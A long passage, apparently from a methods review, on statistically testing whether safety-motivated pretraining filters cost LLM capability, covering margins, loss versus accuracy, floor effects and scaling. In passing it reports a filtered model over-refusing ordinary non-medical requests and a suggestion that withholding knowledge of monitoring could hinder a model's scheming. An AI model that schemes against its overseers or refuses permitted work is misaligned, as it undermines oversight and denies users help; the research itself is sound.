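A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always choose one wide enough to pass the non-inferiority test, so passing adds nothing to what the interval already shows. In the running example, the 90% interval extends to −4.1, so a margin of 5 points chosen afterwards would "show" non-inferiority. Someone with a much worse experiment could do the same with a margin of 15.

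Bonás and colleagues tested whether a vector calculated from the original model's own unsafe responses had similar effects to one calculated from those of a compressed copy. After they had seen the main results, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points, and all five 98% intervals fell within it. They call the analysis exploratory, and say that they neither specified the margin in advance nor had independent grounds to consider it negligible.

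The result also depended on the width of the intervals. The main analysis used wider intervals that allowed for 18 comparisons, and one of them ran from −7.01 to +3.15 points, just outside the margin. This is not a failed test, because five equivalence claims do not require intervals that wide. But it shows why researchers should fix the margin and the confidence level before anyone knows which choices will succeed.

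Singh's audit had a similar problem. For ten days, a published version used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin, and by that standard four claims were based on too few questions. When he went back to the 2-point margin he had registered in advance, only one was. He withdrew the earlier figures because a measured result is not a limit agreed to beforehand.

The benchmarks, question format and scoring rules also need to be chosen before the experiment, since changing them can affect the conclusion as much as changing the margin. Singh rescored one unchanged model on 1,000 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, using two standard rules for finding the final answer in its text. Accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary measure before the experiment and reporting every secondary measure, including those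 that look bad.

A study that set no margin in advance can still be useful, because its confidence interval is just as valid. A developer who already knows that a 3-point drop would be unacceptable can compare the interval with that limit, which does not depend on the study's results. Researchers therefore have a good reason to publish the interval and the individual answers, whatever they conclude from them.

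### Several benchmarks

If a paper claims that a data change lowers scores by less than 2 points on each of seven benchmarks, the changed model has to pass the non-inferiority test on all seven. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. The claim is false if the true drop is 2 points or more on even one benchmark, and the model would pass the test on that benchmark at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other six tests as well cannot raise that probability.

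Requiring a pass on every benchmark reduces power. If each of seven independent tests has 80% power and there are no true differences, the chance of passing all seven is only 21%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 97% power on each benchmark, and roughly twice as many questions. On MMLU, at 14% disagreement and a margin of 2 points, the number of questions needed rises from 2,164 to about 4,300. The loss of power is smaller if results tend to rise and fall together across benchmarks.

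When the claim is that every drop is smaller than the margin, each added benchmark is another chance for the claim to fail. In a test for a difference, by contrast, correcting for more benchmarks makes it easier to report that nothing was significant. Authors claiming no loss might therefore be tempted to leave out benchmarks that look risky, so they should fix the list in advance, along with the margin.

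Researchers who make a separate claim for each comparison and report whichever ones succeed must correct for multiple comparisons. With five such claims, the chance that at least one is false can reach about 23% if every true difference is at the margin. Bonás and colleagues therefore used a 1% level for each of their five comparisons. Choi and colleagues also corrected their equivalence tests for the 12 models they compared.

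Authors can also make a claim about the average score, which takes only one statistical test, but the average can mask a large drop on one benchmark if the others change little. Tice and colleagues trained a model without text about AI, and its average score fell by 1.4 points. A claim that the average fell by less than 2 points might be supported if the interval were narrow enough. But the model's score fell by 5 points on CUTE, which tests working with letters, and that result alone would rule out a claim that every benchmark stayed within the same margin.

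## Is held-out loss or benchmark accuracy the better measure?

Benchmarks need thousands of questions partly because accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right. Suppose a baseline model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.50 and the most likely wrong answer 0.20, and a data change moves these to 0.35 and 0.30. The model is much less sure of the right answer, but it still gets the question right, so accuracy doesn't change. A far smaller shift, to 0.32 and 0.33, would then make the answer wrong and lower accuracy.

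Held-out loss has no such threshold. The negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability rises from 0.69 to 1.05 in the first step and to 1.14 in the second, so the larger shift counts for more. Every token of the test text contributes in this way, and text is plentiful. Suppose researchers compare two models on 5,000 documents, and the difference in held-out loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across documents. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.0007, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.002, which is less than 0.1% of a held-out loss of 2.5.

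This precision applies to the two trained models. As with accuracy, more test text does not reduce variation between seeds. Precision is also useful only if the measure tracks the capabilities a developer wants to keep.

### Measures between loss and accuracy

Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the held-out loss. A held-out loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

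Both figures depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Bits per byte avoids this problem:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text)/(number of bytes in the text).

A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one ordinary English letter. Researchers can calculate bits per byte for a whole document, or only for the correct answer to a benchmark question. In the earlier question about the Earth's core, the answer "iron" takes four bytes. If a model gives "iron" a probability of 1/16, the loss is 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If the probability falls to 1/32, the loss rises to 1.25 bits per byte, even if "iron" is still the model's first choice.

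*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) compared several other measures that use the probabilities of the answer options. The table applies them to the same question, without the usual correction for answer length. Before the data change, the model gives "iron" a probability of 0.06, "magma" 0.04, and "basalt" and "quartz" 0.01 each. After the change, each probability is half as large.

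| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: is the correct answer the most probable option? | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Total probability of all the options | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Correct answer's share of that total | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The probability of the correct answer has halved, but the model is no worse at choosing among the options. It may have lost some knowledge of geology, or it may only have become less likely to answer in one word. A more sensitive measure picks up both changes, so it can show a drop that a user wouldn't notice.

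### Do continuous measures pick the better corpus?

Magnusson and colleagues tested these measures on decisions about data. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Some corpora were public web collections, and others were variants with a source removed or a different quality filter.

Decision accuracy is how often a small experiment picks the same winner from a pair of corpora as the largest models do. The winner of each pair was the corpus whose three 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks in the cloze format. Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of single 150-million-parameter models was right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and each of these models takes about 2% as much compute as one of the largest. With 25 corpora there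 are 300 pairs, so the small models still picked the wrong corpus about 60 times.

At small sizes, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all options predicted the winning corpus at least as well as accuracy did on most benchmarks. The gain was largest in programming, where small models solve almost no problems. Their accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which corpus is better, but the probability they gave to correct solutions predicted the winner about 80% of the time. With probabilities in place of accuracy, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks at 0.01% of the target compute, roughly the compute needed to train a model with 10 million parameters.

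The two simple probabilities lost their advantage as the small experiment approached the size of the target model. Accuracy and the measures that penalise wrong answers then tended to predict better, and the simple probabilities sometimes became worse predictors with more compute. A developer testing a 7-billion-parameter model therefore can't assume that the probability of the correct answer is a better guide than accuracy.

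Decision accuracy also measures only whether an experiment ranks two corpora correctly, whereas a safety study claiming no capability loss needs an estimate of how far apart they are. Many of the 300 pairs differ a great deal, and a corpus and its lightly filtered copy are probably harder to rank than a typical pair. The largest models' scores also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some corpora on most benchmarks, so comparing accuracy in a single pair of runs could miss a small capability loss.

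### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues used the same 25 corpora to study why some benchmarks rank data better than others. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/average score

noise = standard deviation of a run's last checkpoints/average score of those checkpoints.

The signal-to-noise ratio measures signal by comparing models trained on different corpora with similar amounts of compute. It measures noise from late checkpoints because these take little compute to obtain and, in repeated runs, their noise correlated with variation between seeds.

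Neither signal nor noise predicted decision accuracy well by itself, but their ratio was a much better predictor, with an R² of 0.63 across benchmarks. This makes sense, because a benchmark can only distinguish between corpora reliably if the differences between their scores are large relative to the random variation in each score.

They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with the bits per byte of its correct answers. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy when 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking at 1 billion. Minerva MATH consists of mathematics problems and MBPP of short programming tasks.

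| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
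| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the 30 benchmarks. For the usual scores in mathematics and programming, the low ratios of 1.2 and 2.0 give no sign that the benchmarks can distinguish the corpora. If 25 equally good models differed only by random noise, the gap between the best and the worst would still average about four standard deviations.

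Heineman and colleagues, however, calculate decision accuracy by ranking the small and large models on the same measure. A high figure for bits per byte therefore shows that small models predict the bits per byte of large ones, but not necessarily how many problems the large ones solve. Magnusson and colleagues found that this distinction matters in mathematics. The probability that small models assigned to the correct answer barely predicted which corpus would give the best accuracy at 1 billion parameters, but it was right more than 80% of the time when the large models were also ranked by probability. Models of that size may solve too few mathematics problems for their accuracy to rank corpora reliably.

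Heineman and colleagues also raised the signal-to-noise ratio of MMLU by keeping only 16 of its 57 subjects, which improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points. A safety study should be cautious about doing the same, because a subject whose scores vary little across ordinary corpora may still be the one that a particular filter damages. Dropping that subject would make the study less likely to find the damage.

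### Converting held-out loss into compute

A rise of 0.005 in held-out loss means little to most readers. One can make it meaningful by asking how much compute the baseline recipe would have needed to reach the same value. Magnusson and colleagues give a common formula for how held-out loss falls as training compute C grows:

L(C) = A/C^α + E.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest, A/C^α, is the reducible loss. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from models of several sizes.

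Suppose both models used compute C, and the changed model's reducible loss is r times the baseline's. The baseline recipe would have reached the changed model's held-out loss with a smaller amount of compute, C_b, where

C_b/C = r^(−1/α).

If α is 0.05 and the reducible loss rises by 0.5%, the ratio is 1.005^(−20), or about 0.905. The data change therefore raises the loss as much as cutting training compute by roughly 10%. This value of α is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The equivalent cut in compute would be 5% with α at 0.10 and 15% with α at 0.03.

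If the model's held-out loss is 2.5 and the irreducible part is 1.5, a 0.5% rise in the reducible part takes the total from 2.500 to 2.505. Two losses that look identical in a table can thus differ by the equivalent of a tenth of the training budget. The exponent in this calculation applies only to the reducible part. Applying it to the whole loss, which rises by 0.2%, would put the difference at only 4% of the budget.

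Converting loss to compute also makes seed variation look much larger. If held-out loss has a standard deviation of 0.002 between seeds, the minimum detectable effect with one run per arm is 0.008, or about 15% of compute in this example. To show that a data change loses the equivalent of less than 2% of compute, a developer would need to rule out a rise in loss of about 0.001. A non-inferiority test with one run per arm would have 80% power to do this only if the standard deviation between seeds were below 0.0003. Developers may therefore need repeated runs to show that a change stays within a strict margin, even with a measure as steady as held-out loss.

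### Rathi and Radford's medical filter

Rathi and Radford used this conversion to measure how well their filter removed medical knowledge. Their filtered models came in six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each one, they found the baseline compute that gave the same held-out loss by drawing straight lines between neighbouring baseline models on a logarithmic plot. This avoids estimating E, provided the matching point lies within the range of the baselines.

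They measured held-out loss separately on three kinds of text. Articles from PubMed represented medical knowledge, which they wanted the model to lose. Biology papers from bioRxiv represented the closest knowledge they wanted to keep, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers, a philosophy archive, represented everything else. They used a language model to remove documents that belonged in a different group, then removed stray tokens.

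On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal did only as well as a baseline trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the factor was about 30. The 7,000 figure is probably less reliable because it seems to require extending the baseline curve well below the smallest baseline model. If compute grows with the square of model size, that model used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. The method is more reliable for text that the filter was supposed to leave alone, because the matching baseline should be close in size to the filtered model.

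An experiment with 521-million-parameter models varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. At any given held-out loss on medical text, filtering tokens left the model better at predicting biology papers than filtering documents did. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were labeled medical, so document filtering also removed a lot of non-medical text.

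More aggressive filters raised held-out loss on the retained text too. In their discussion, Rathi and Radford quantify the slowdown on medical text, but for biology and general text they say only that token filtering does less harm than document filtering. That comparison supports choosing token filtering over document filtering. Claiming that the harm is negligible would also require converting the harm on retained text into an equivalent amount of compute and setting a margin below which it counts as negligible.

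### When equal held-out loss hides a difference

Developers use held-out loss as a stand-in for ability because better predictors usually answer more questions correctly. But a data change can alter that relationship. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare models' loss on ordinary text with their loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. For models trained on one corpus, the points fell close to a curve of the form

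L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where K and κ are fitted constants and each E is the lowest loss that training on that corpus can reach. The curve hardly moved when the researchers changed the model's size, its optimiser settings or even its basic design. It moved substantially when they changed the corpus.

Two models trained on the same data should therefore do about equally well on the benchmarks if their held-out loss is equal. But a study of a data change compares models trained on different data, which can shift the curve. The largest shifts were between entirely different corpora, and a filter that removes a few percent of documents probably causes a much smaller one. Still, even removing duplicates from a single corpus, The Pile, shifted the curve slightly. A study that relies on held-out loss needs benchmark results to show that the shift is small in its own case.

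Models trained on the same data can also have nearly identical pretraining loss but perform differently once adapted to a task, as Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. In their experiments, larger models beat smaller ones, and models that kept training after their loss had stopped falling beat earlier checkpoints. Models trained with an extra objective designed to worsen later performance did worse.

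This proves that equal loss does not guarantee equal ability, but it is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining. Liu and colleagues used artificial text simple enough for models to approach the lowest possible loss, and most of their models filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They write that getting this close to the lowest possible loss with real large-scale text is currently too expensive. This difference from ordinary pretraining may explain why model size mattered in their experiments but hardly at all in those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

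Allen-Zhu calls pretraining loss an unreliable proxy because natural text mixes many skills. He reports that models like Mamba, which store earlier text in a compressed summary, often reach low perplexity early by memorising quickly, yet reason poorly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues included Mamba and found it on nearly the same curve as other designs. The two results are compatible, because their nine benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, while Allen-Zhu's complaint is about multi-step reasoning. Held-out loss may therefore be a good guide to knowledge and common sense but a poor guide to multi-step reasoning.

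### Averages, confidence and the choice of text

Even a serious decline in a rare skill barely changes the average held-out loss. Suppose 0.1% of the tokens in the test text depend on some skill, and the data change lowers the probability of the correct token by 39% on those tokens. The loss on them rises by 0.5, but the average rises by only 0.0005. With the figures used earlier, that is equivalent to training with about 1% less compute.

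Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this problem in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. If a model of a common type can confidently copy a long enough string of bits, there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost no effect on its average loss. For example, a model copying 999 zeros followed by a 1 might predict each zero with near certainty but give the 1 a probability of 0.01. The copy would be wrong, but the average loss would be only about 0.005.

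They also showed that loss mixes correctness with confidence. Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. If it is right a share a of the time, its loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 60% of the time with confidence c = 0.60 has a loss of 0.67, while one that is right 70% of the time with c = 0.95 has a loss of 0.93. The second model is more accurate, but its loss is higher because it is far too sure of its wrong answers. A data change that mainly affects confidence could therefore look like a capability loss, or hide a real one.

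*Damage Predicts Recovery*, a 2026 paper on compressing models for financial work, ranked compression methods by perplexity on Wikipedia text. That ranking matched the average drop on classification tasks but not the drop on questions that require numerical answers. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on the numerical questions. A third method, Wanda, preserved much more of the model's classification performance than of its ability to answer numerical questions, which largely collapsed, and no single average could have shown that difference.

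The choice of test text can also favour one arm. Suppose a filter removes a subject that makes up 5% of the original corpus, and the loss on that subject rises by 0.3. On test text drawn from the original corpus, the average loss rises by 0.015, equivalent to 26% of compute by the earlier example's conversion. The filter could then seem very harmful even if the model predicts everything else as well as before. On text drawn from the filtered corpus, the same model would show no increase in loss. It might even have a lower loss than the baseline, because it trained on more of that kind of text. Similarly, a model trained on synthetic documents will have an advantage on test text that includes such documents.

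Using separate test texts for each subject, as Rathi and Radford do, largely solves this problem, but the researchers still have to choose which subjects to include. Papers from arXiv and PhilPapers cover science and philosophy well but contain little ordinary conversation.

### Where accuracy misleads

Accuracy is easier to interpret than held-out loss, because a developer who wants a model to answer science questions can see how many it gets right. But accuracy is uninformative when the task is too hard, as it was for Rathi and Radford's smaller models. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, followed by three more people, each described as born in the same year as one of the first three. Models with 1.3 billion parameters could only guess the second group's birth years.

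A study of small models can use a continuous measure, such as loss on the correct answers, to look for harm that accuracy cannot show. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe a Mamba model that never rose above chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the same kind of curve as on easier benchmarks. However, a lower probability for correct answers is only indirect evidence that a larger model would get more of them wrong.

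Benchmark accuracy also depends on the evaluation format, and the effect can be large, as the 18-point difference between the two published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 3 8B shows. Heineman and colleagues list evaluation settings as a source of noise that they did not study. Even when both arms use the same format, a data change can interact with it. For example, synthetic documents written as questions and answers might help a model with lettered options without teaching it anything about the subject.

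Rathi and Radford's experiments show how much practice with a question format can raise benchmark accuracy. They trained their largest models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions before testing them, and accuracy on unseen questions from the same datasets rose from 23%, about the level of guessing, to 66%. That is a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining, so the models probably already had much of the knowledge they needed and improved largely by learning how to answer. A filter that happened to remove quizzes and exam guides could lower accuracy by taking away this practice, and researchers might mistake the drop for lost knowledge.

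Giving every arm the same practice makes the comparison fairer. Rathi and Radford also scored the models in the cloze format before this practice and found generally the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the result comes from the format.

### The claim that each measure can support

Held-out loss can support a claim about efficiency, such as "on general scientific text, the filter raises loss by less than a 5% cut in training compute would". The claim requires a named test text, an interval that includes seed variation, and a baseline measured at several sizes. The claim does not extend to particular skills.

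Accuracy can support a claim about performance, such as "the filtered model's MMLU accuracy in the cloze format is at most 1 point lower". Such a claim is closer to what users care about than one about held-out loss, but it covers fewer abilities and usually needs a wider margin. When accuracy is near chance, bits per byte on correct answers is a useful third measure, though developers should check that it predicts accuracy in larger models before relying on it.

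A study needs both held-out loss and benchmark accuracy because each can catch failures that the other misses, and comparing them helps explain a drop. When Tice and colleagues added alignment documents throughout training, PIQA accuracy fell by 11 points. If held-out loss on ordinary web text had also risen, the likely explanation would be broad damage, perhaps from the rebuilt training mix. If the loss had stayed the same, the problem would more likely be narrower, such as how the model handles that kind of question, and a developer might be able to fix it easily in post-training.

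## Which capability losses would small models and standard benchmarks miss?

A well-designed non-inferiority test can show that scores on the chosen benchmarks fell by less than a set margin. A developer needs more evidence than this to claim that a safety method has no alignment tax. Even with many runs and narrow confidence intervals, a study can miss a capability loss that appears only in skills the benchmarks don't test, in larger models, or after post-training.

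### Questions close to the removed text

To check for damage near the removed text, O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately from the MMLU subjects they considered unrelated. Damage is most likely in these two biology subjects, but they contain only 454 questions. If the filtered and unfiltered models disagree on 15% of questions, the minimum detectable effect is 5.1 points for biology, compared with 0.9 points for the other 53 subjects.

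They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because those questions overlap with WMDP-Bio, the dual-use biology benchmark on which the filter was meant to lower scores. This keeps the target separate from everything else, but also leaves out some of the harmless questions closest to it. The "unrelated" group still includes anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine, which Rathi and Radford classed as medical. These four subjects make up 845 of the group's roughly 13,300 questions, so a 10-point drop in all four would lower the group's score by only about 0.6 points.

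O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", so it probably also removed ordinary writing about food safety and public health. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, compared with 0.94% when they also ran the flagged documents through a classifier with a lenient threshold. They acknowledge that removing this much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not cover. Harmless questions written from the removed documents would test for this more directly. Detecting a 3-point drop would take about 1,300 questions if the filtered and unfiltered models disagreed on 15% of them.

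Tice and colleagues trained a model without most text about AI, but none of their benchmarks includes questions about AI. The model may be worse at explaining how AI systems exploit badly specified goals, or at helping a researcher design a safety test. Questions drawn from alignment papers, general machine learning and the rest of computer science would show whether it is, and how far any loss extends beyond alignment.

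Developers might disagree about whether to count this as a loss. Rathi and Radford suggest that removing information about how developers test and monitor models might make it harder for a model to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. A developer with that aim would want the model to be ignorant of alignment research, but the same ignorance is a capability loss in a model that is supposed to help with that research.

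Some lost knowledge is also easy to replace. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The models lacked the facts but could still understand and use them when they were supplied. A similar loss of harmless biology would therefore matter less in an assistant that can search the literature.

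### Skills far from the changed data

A data change can also affect skills that seem unrelated to it, and computer code is the best-studied case. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of web text and code, with five seeds for each mixture. More code made the models better at arithmetic and at translating English sentences into logical formulas, but worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, inferring what a speaker meant, and answering some general-knowledge questions. Removing code to limit a model's hacking skills might therefore also weaken its arithmetic.

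For each task in BigBench, a large and varied collection of tests, Petty and colleagues fitted a line relating the score to the share of code in the training data. They then refitted the lines with the shares shuffled to see what chance would produce. On multiple-choice tasks, with the total amount of training text held fixed, the real slopes varied much more across tasks than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), but their average did not differ significantly. More code had helped some tasks and harmed others, which an average over tasks could have hidden. The paper describes code as helpful on balance, but this comparison of averages does not support that conclusion.

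In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern at 470 million parameters. A model trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on language reasoning and 3.4% lower on world knowledge, in relative terms, than a model trained on no code. At 75% code, the world knowledge score was 31% lower than with no code. They trained one model for each share of code, so the two smaller differences could be noise, but the 31% drop probably isn't.

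Filtering out toxic (insulting, threatening or obscene) text is an older example. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues used an automatic classifier to remove toxic documents and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. The models produced less toxic text but did worse on question answering. They also became worse at recognising toxic text, according to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023). The survey cites evidence that such filters marginalise dialects and mentions of minority identities, an effect that a benchmark written in standard English would probably miss.

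One reason for the drop may be that the filter removed good writing. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher average text quality than the least toxic ones, and that books were the most toxic and most readable source. A filter can therefore remove kinds of text it wasn't meant to target.

Two 2025 studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss found that, after safety training, models pretrained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need examples of bad behavior to learn to avoid it, but does not need dangerous scientific facts. This would explain why their own filter worked better.

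The five pretraining studies discussed earlier also did not test long tasks, in which small losses can accumulate. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model cannot recover from a mistake, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 61% of such tasks, while one that does so 98% of the time would finish 36%. A 1-point drop on short questions could pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin even if it corresponded to a much larger drop on long tasks.

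### When the baseline is mostly guessing

Floor effects, which kept Rathi and Radford from giving multiple-choice tests to their smaller models, also weaken tests on models that score somewhat above chance.

Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions and guesses on the others. If it forgets a share f of the answers it knew, its score falls by

f × (score − 25 points).

The table shows the effect of forgetting a tenth of those answers. The last column gives the number of questions needed to detect the drop with 80% power at 15% disagreement, ignoring seed variation.

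| Baseline score | Share of answers known | Drop after forgetting a tenth | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 6.0 points | about 330 |
| 55% | 40% | 3.0 | about 1,300 |
| 35% | 13% | 1.0 | about 11,800 |
| 28% | 4% | 0.3 | about 131,000 |

The same proportional loss is easy to detect in a strong model and practically impossible to detect in a weak one.

In one test, Petty and colleagues asked models to translate sentences in which a familiar grammatical structure appears in a new position. When the answer had to be a long logical formula, accuracy stayed near zero whatever the share of code in the pretraining data. When the answers used a simpler notation, the fitted lines rose by about 15 to 17 points as the share of code went from zero to 100%, the largest effect they found on this family of tests. Someone who had used only the original notation might have concluded that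 code made little difference to this skill.

Researchers often handle floor effects by dropping benchmarks on which models score at chance. For their 470-million-parameter models, Aryabumi and colleagues kept only benchmarks on which every model scored above chance. This is reasonable for comparing recipes, but risky for a claim of no capability loss. If a data change destroyed a skill, the changed model would score at chance on the benchmark that tests it, and the rule would exclude that benchmark. It is safer to keep every benchmark on which the baseline scores well above chance.

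### Effects that grow or shrink with model size

In the 2021 experiments mentioned at the start, a prompt made small models worse at programming and large ones better. This is early evidence that capability loss can depend on model size. The experiments didn't change the pretraining data, but size also matters for data changes.

Rathi and Radford found that their filter became more effective as models grew. On medical text, the filtered models improved more slowly with extra compute than the unfiltered ones did. The earlier formula for reducible loss shows what follows from this. If the baseline's reducible loss falls in proportion to 1/C^α and the filtered recipe's in proportion to 1/C^β, the filtered model's compute divided by the baseline compute that gives the same loss is proportional to

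C^(1 − β/α).

When β is smaller than α, the gap keeps growing with compute. The developer wants this for medical text, which the filter targets, but it could also happen on text that the model is meant to learn. Suppose β is just 1% smaller than α on that text, and a small filtered model needs 2% more compute than the baseline to reach the same loss. At 1,000 times the compute, a filtered model would need about 9% more. Over a hundredfold range of compute, the ratio of filtered to baseline compute would change by less than 5%, so the developer could easily miss the trend in a series of small models.

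Aryabumi and colleagues also found a larger loss in a larger model. They compared a model trained on half code and half text throughout with one that switched to mostly text halfway through training. At 470 million parameters, the model that switched scored about 32% lower on programming, in relative terms. At 2.8 billion, it scored 46% lower. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a developer who assumed the 32% gap would hold at 2.8 billion parameters would have underestimated the loss.

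Other side effects shrink with scale. Rathi and Radford tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal activations to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens. With small models, the classifier did worse if the model had been trained on token-filtered data, but this gap closed as the models grew. Their experiments with more aggressive filters suggest that larger models may also be better at learning the retained subjects from whatever text remains. They warn that even the effect on medical knowledge might eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses. They call for experiments on models above 7 billion parameters.

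There is therefore no general rule for adjusting a result from a small model. Magnusson and colleagues found that even choosing the better of two corpora was error-prone with target models only about seven times larger than the small ones. A safety study should measure the difference at several model sizes and report whether it grows with size.

### What replaces the removed text

How a developer compensates for removed documents can also affect capability. For example, Longpre and colleagues found that removing code made models worse at question answering, but Petty and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not hold the amount of training data constant. The drop could be partly due to training on less text.

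Petty and colleagues added code to pretraining data in two ways. In one, they held the total at 132 billion tokens, so code replaced an equal amount of ordinary text. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of ordinary text, added code on top, and compared each model with one trained on the same total number of tokens, all of them ordinary text. Models trained with code were worse at turning active sentences into passive ones in both cases, so a shortage of ordinary text cannot fully explain the harm.

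O'Brien and colleagues repeated some text in pretraining but replaced the removed documents in midtraining. With the milder midtraining filter, they chose replacements that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier, so that the share of scientific text would stay about the same. An appendix gives results for every combination of the strict and mild filters in the two stages.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average |
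|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Strict | Strict | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Strict | Mild | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Mild | Mild | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| Mild | Strict | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

LAMBADA scores were higher after mild midtraining than after strict midtraining, by about 7 points with the strict pretraining filter and about 3 points with the mild one. Biology text is unlikely to have much effect on predicting the last word of a story, so the replacement documents or randomness in midtraining may have caused the difference. A baseline that received the same replacement documents, but with no biology removed, would help separate these explanations.

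The gain on LAMBADA also hides a loss on MMLU, where the model in the last row scores 1.8 points below the baseline despite having a slightly higher average. The baseline is only 19.9 points above chance, so by the formula for guessing, the drop is equivalent to losing the ability to answer about 9% of the questions the baseline could answer without guessing. Some of that loss may be in biology, but probably not all of it. The four biology subjects that O'Brien and colleagues set aside contain only 720 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. If the baseline got half of those right, a fall to pure guessing would lower the MMLU score by only 1.3 points.

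The arms also differ in the compute used for filtering, and this difference matters more for small models because filtering a given corpus takes the same compute whatever model trains on it. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that filtering used compute equal to 0.83% of training compute for their 6.9-billion-parameter model. With the same corpus, that figure would be about 8% for a model a tenth of that size and about 0.08% for one ten times larger. Small experiments therefore overstate the proportion of compute that filtering would add to a large training run.

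### Differences that post-training hides or exposes

Post-training can restore a lost skill, or it can raise a model's benchmark score without restoring much of the skill. If two base models differ by 4 points and the difference disappears after post-training, researchers should also test the same skill with questions unlike those used in post-training. A gap on those questions suggests that post-training hid the loss.

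Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it. This measures losses that fine-tuning cannot easily repair, which is useful for developers who plan to specialise a model, but it may miss losses that affect people who use the model without further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that had not been instruction-tuned, so they did not measure how the filter would affect a finished assistant.

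Sometimes a difference appears only in later training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model pretrained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The model pretrained without medical documents refused other requests almost as often as medical ones. This would make an assistant much less useful, but the model's scores on the non-medical subjects of MMLU did not reveal the problem.

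A study of a data change should therefore test both arms before and after identical post-training. The later tests should include ordinary requests that resemble the filtered subject, which the model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

### Could retuning the mix recover the loss?

Tice and colleagues plausibly suggest that a few adjustments to the data mix would restore the lost scores. Developers would retune a corpus before using it in a commercial model, so a drop measured without retuning may overstate the loss in that model.

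To test the argument, the researchers would need to rule out that a new mixture brought the scores back by chance. If they try ten equally good mixtures, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above average. They would need to train a new model on the chosen mixture with a different seed and test it on benchmarks they did not use to choose the mixture.

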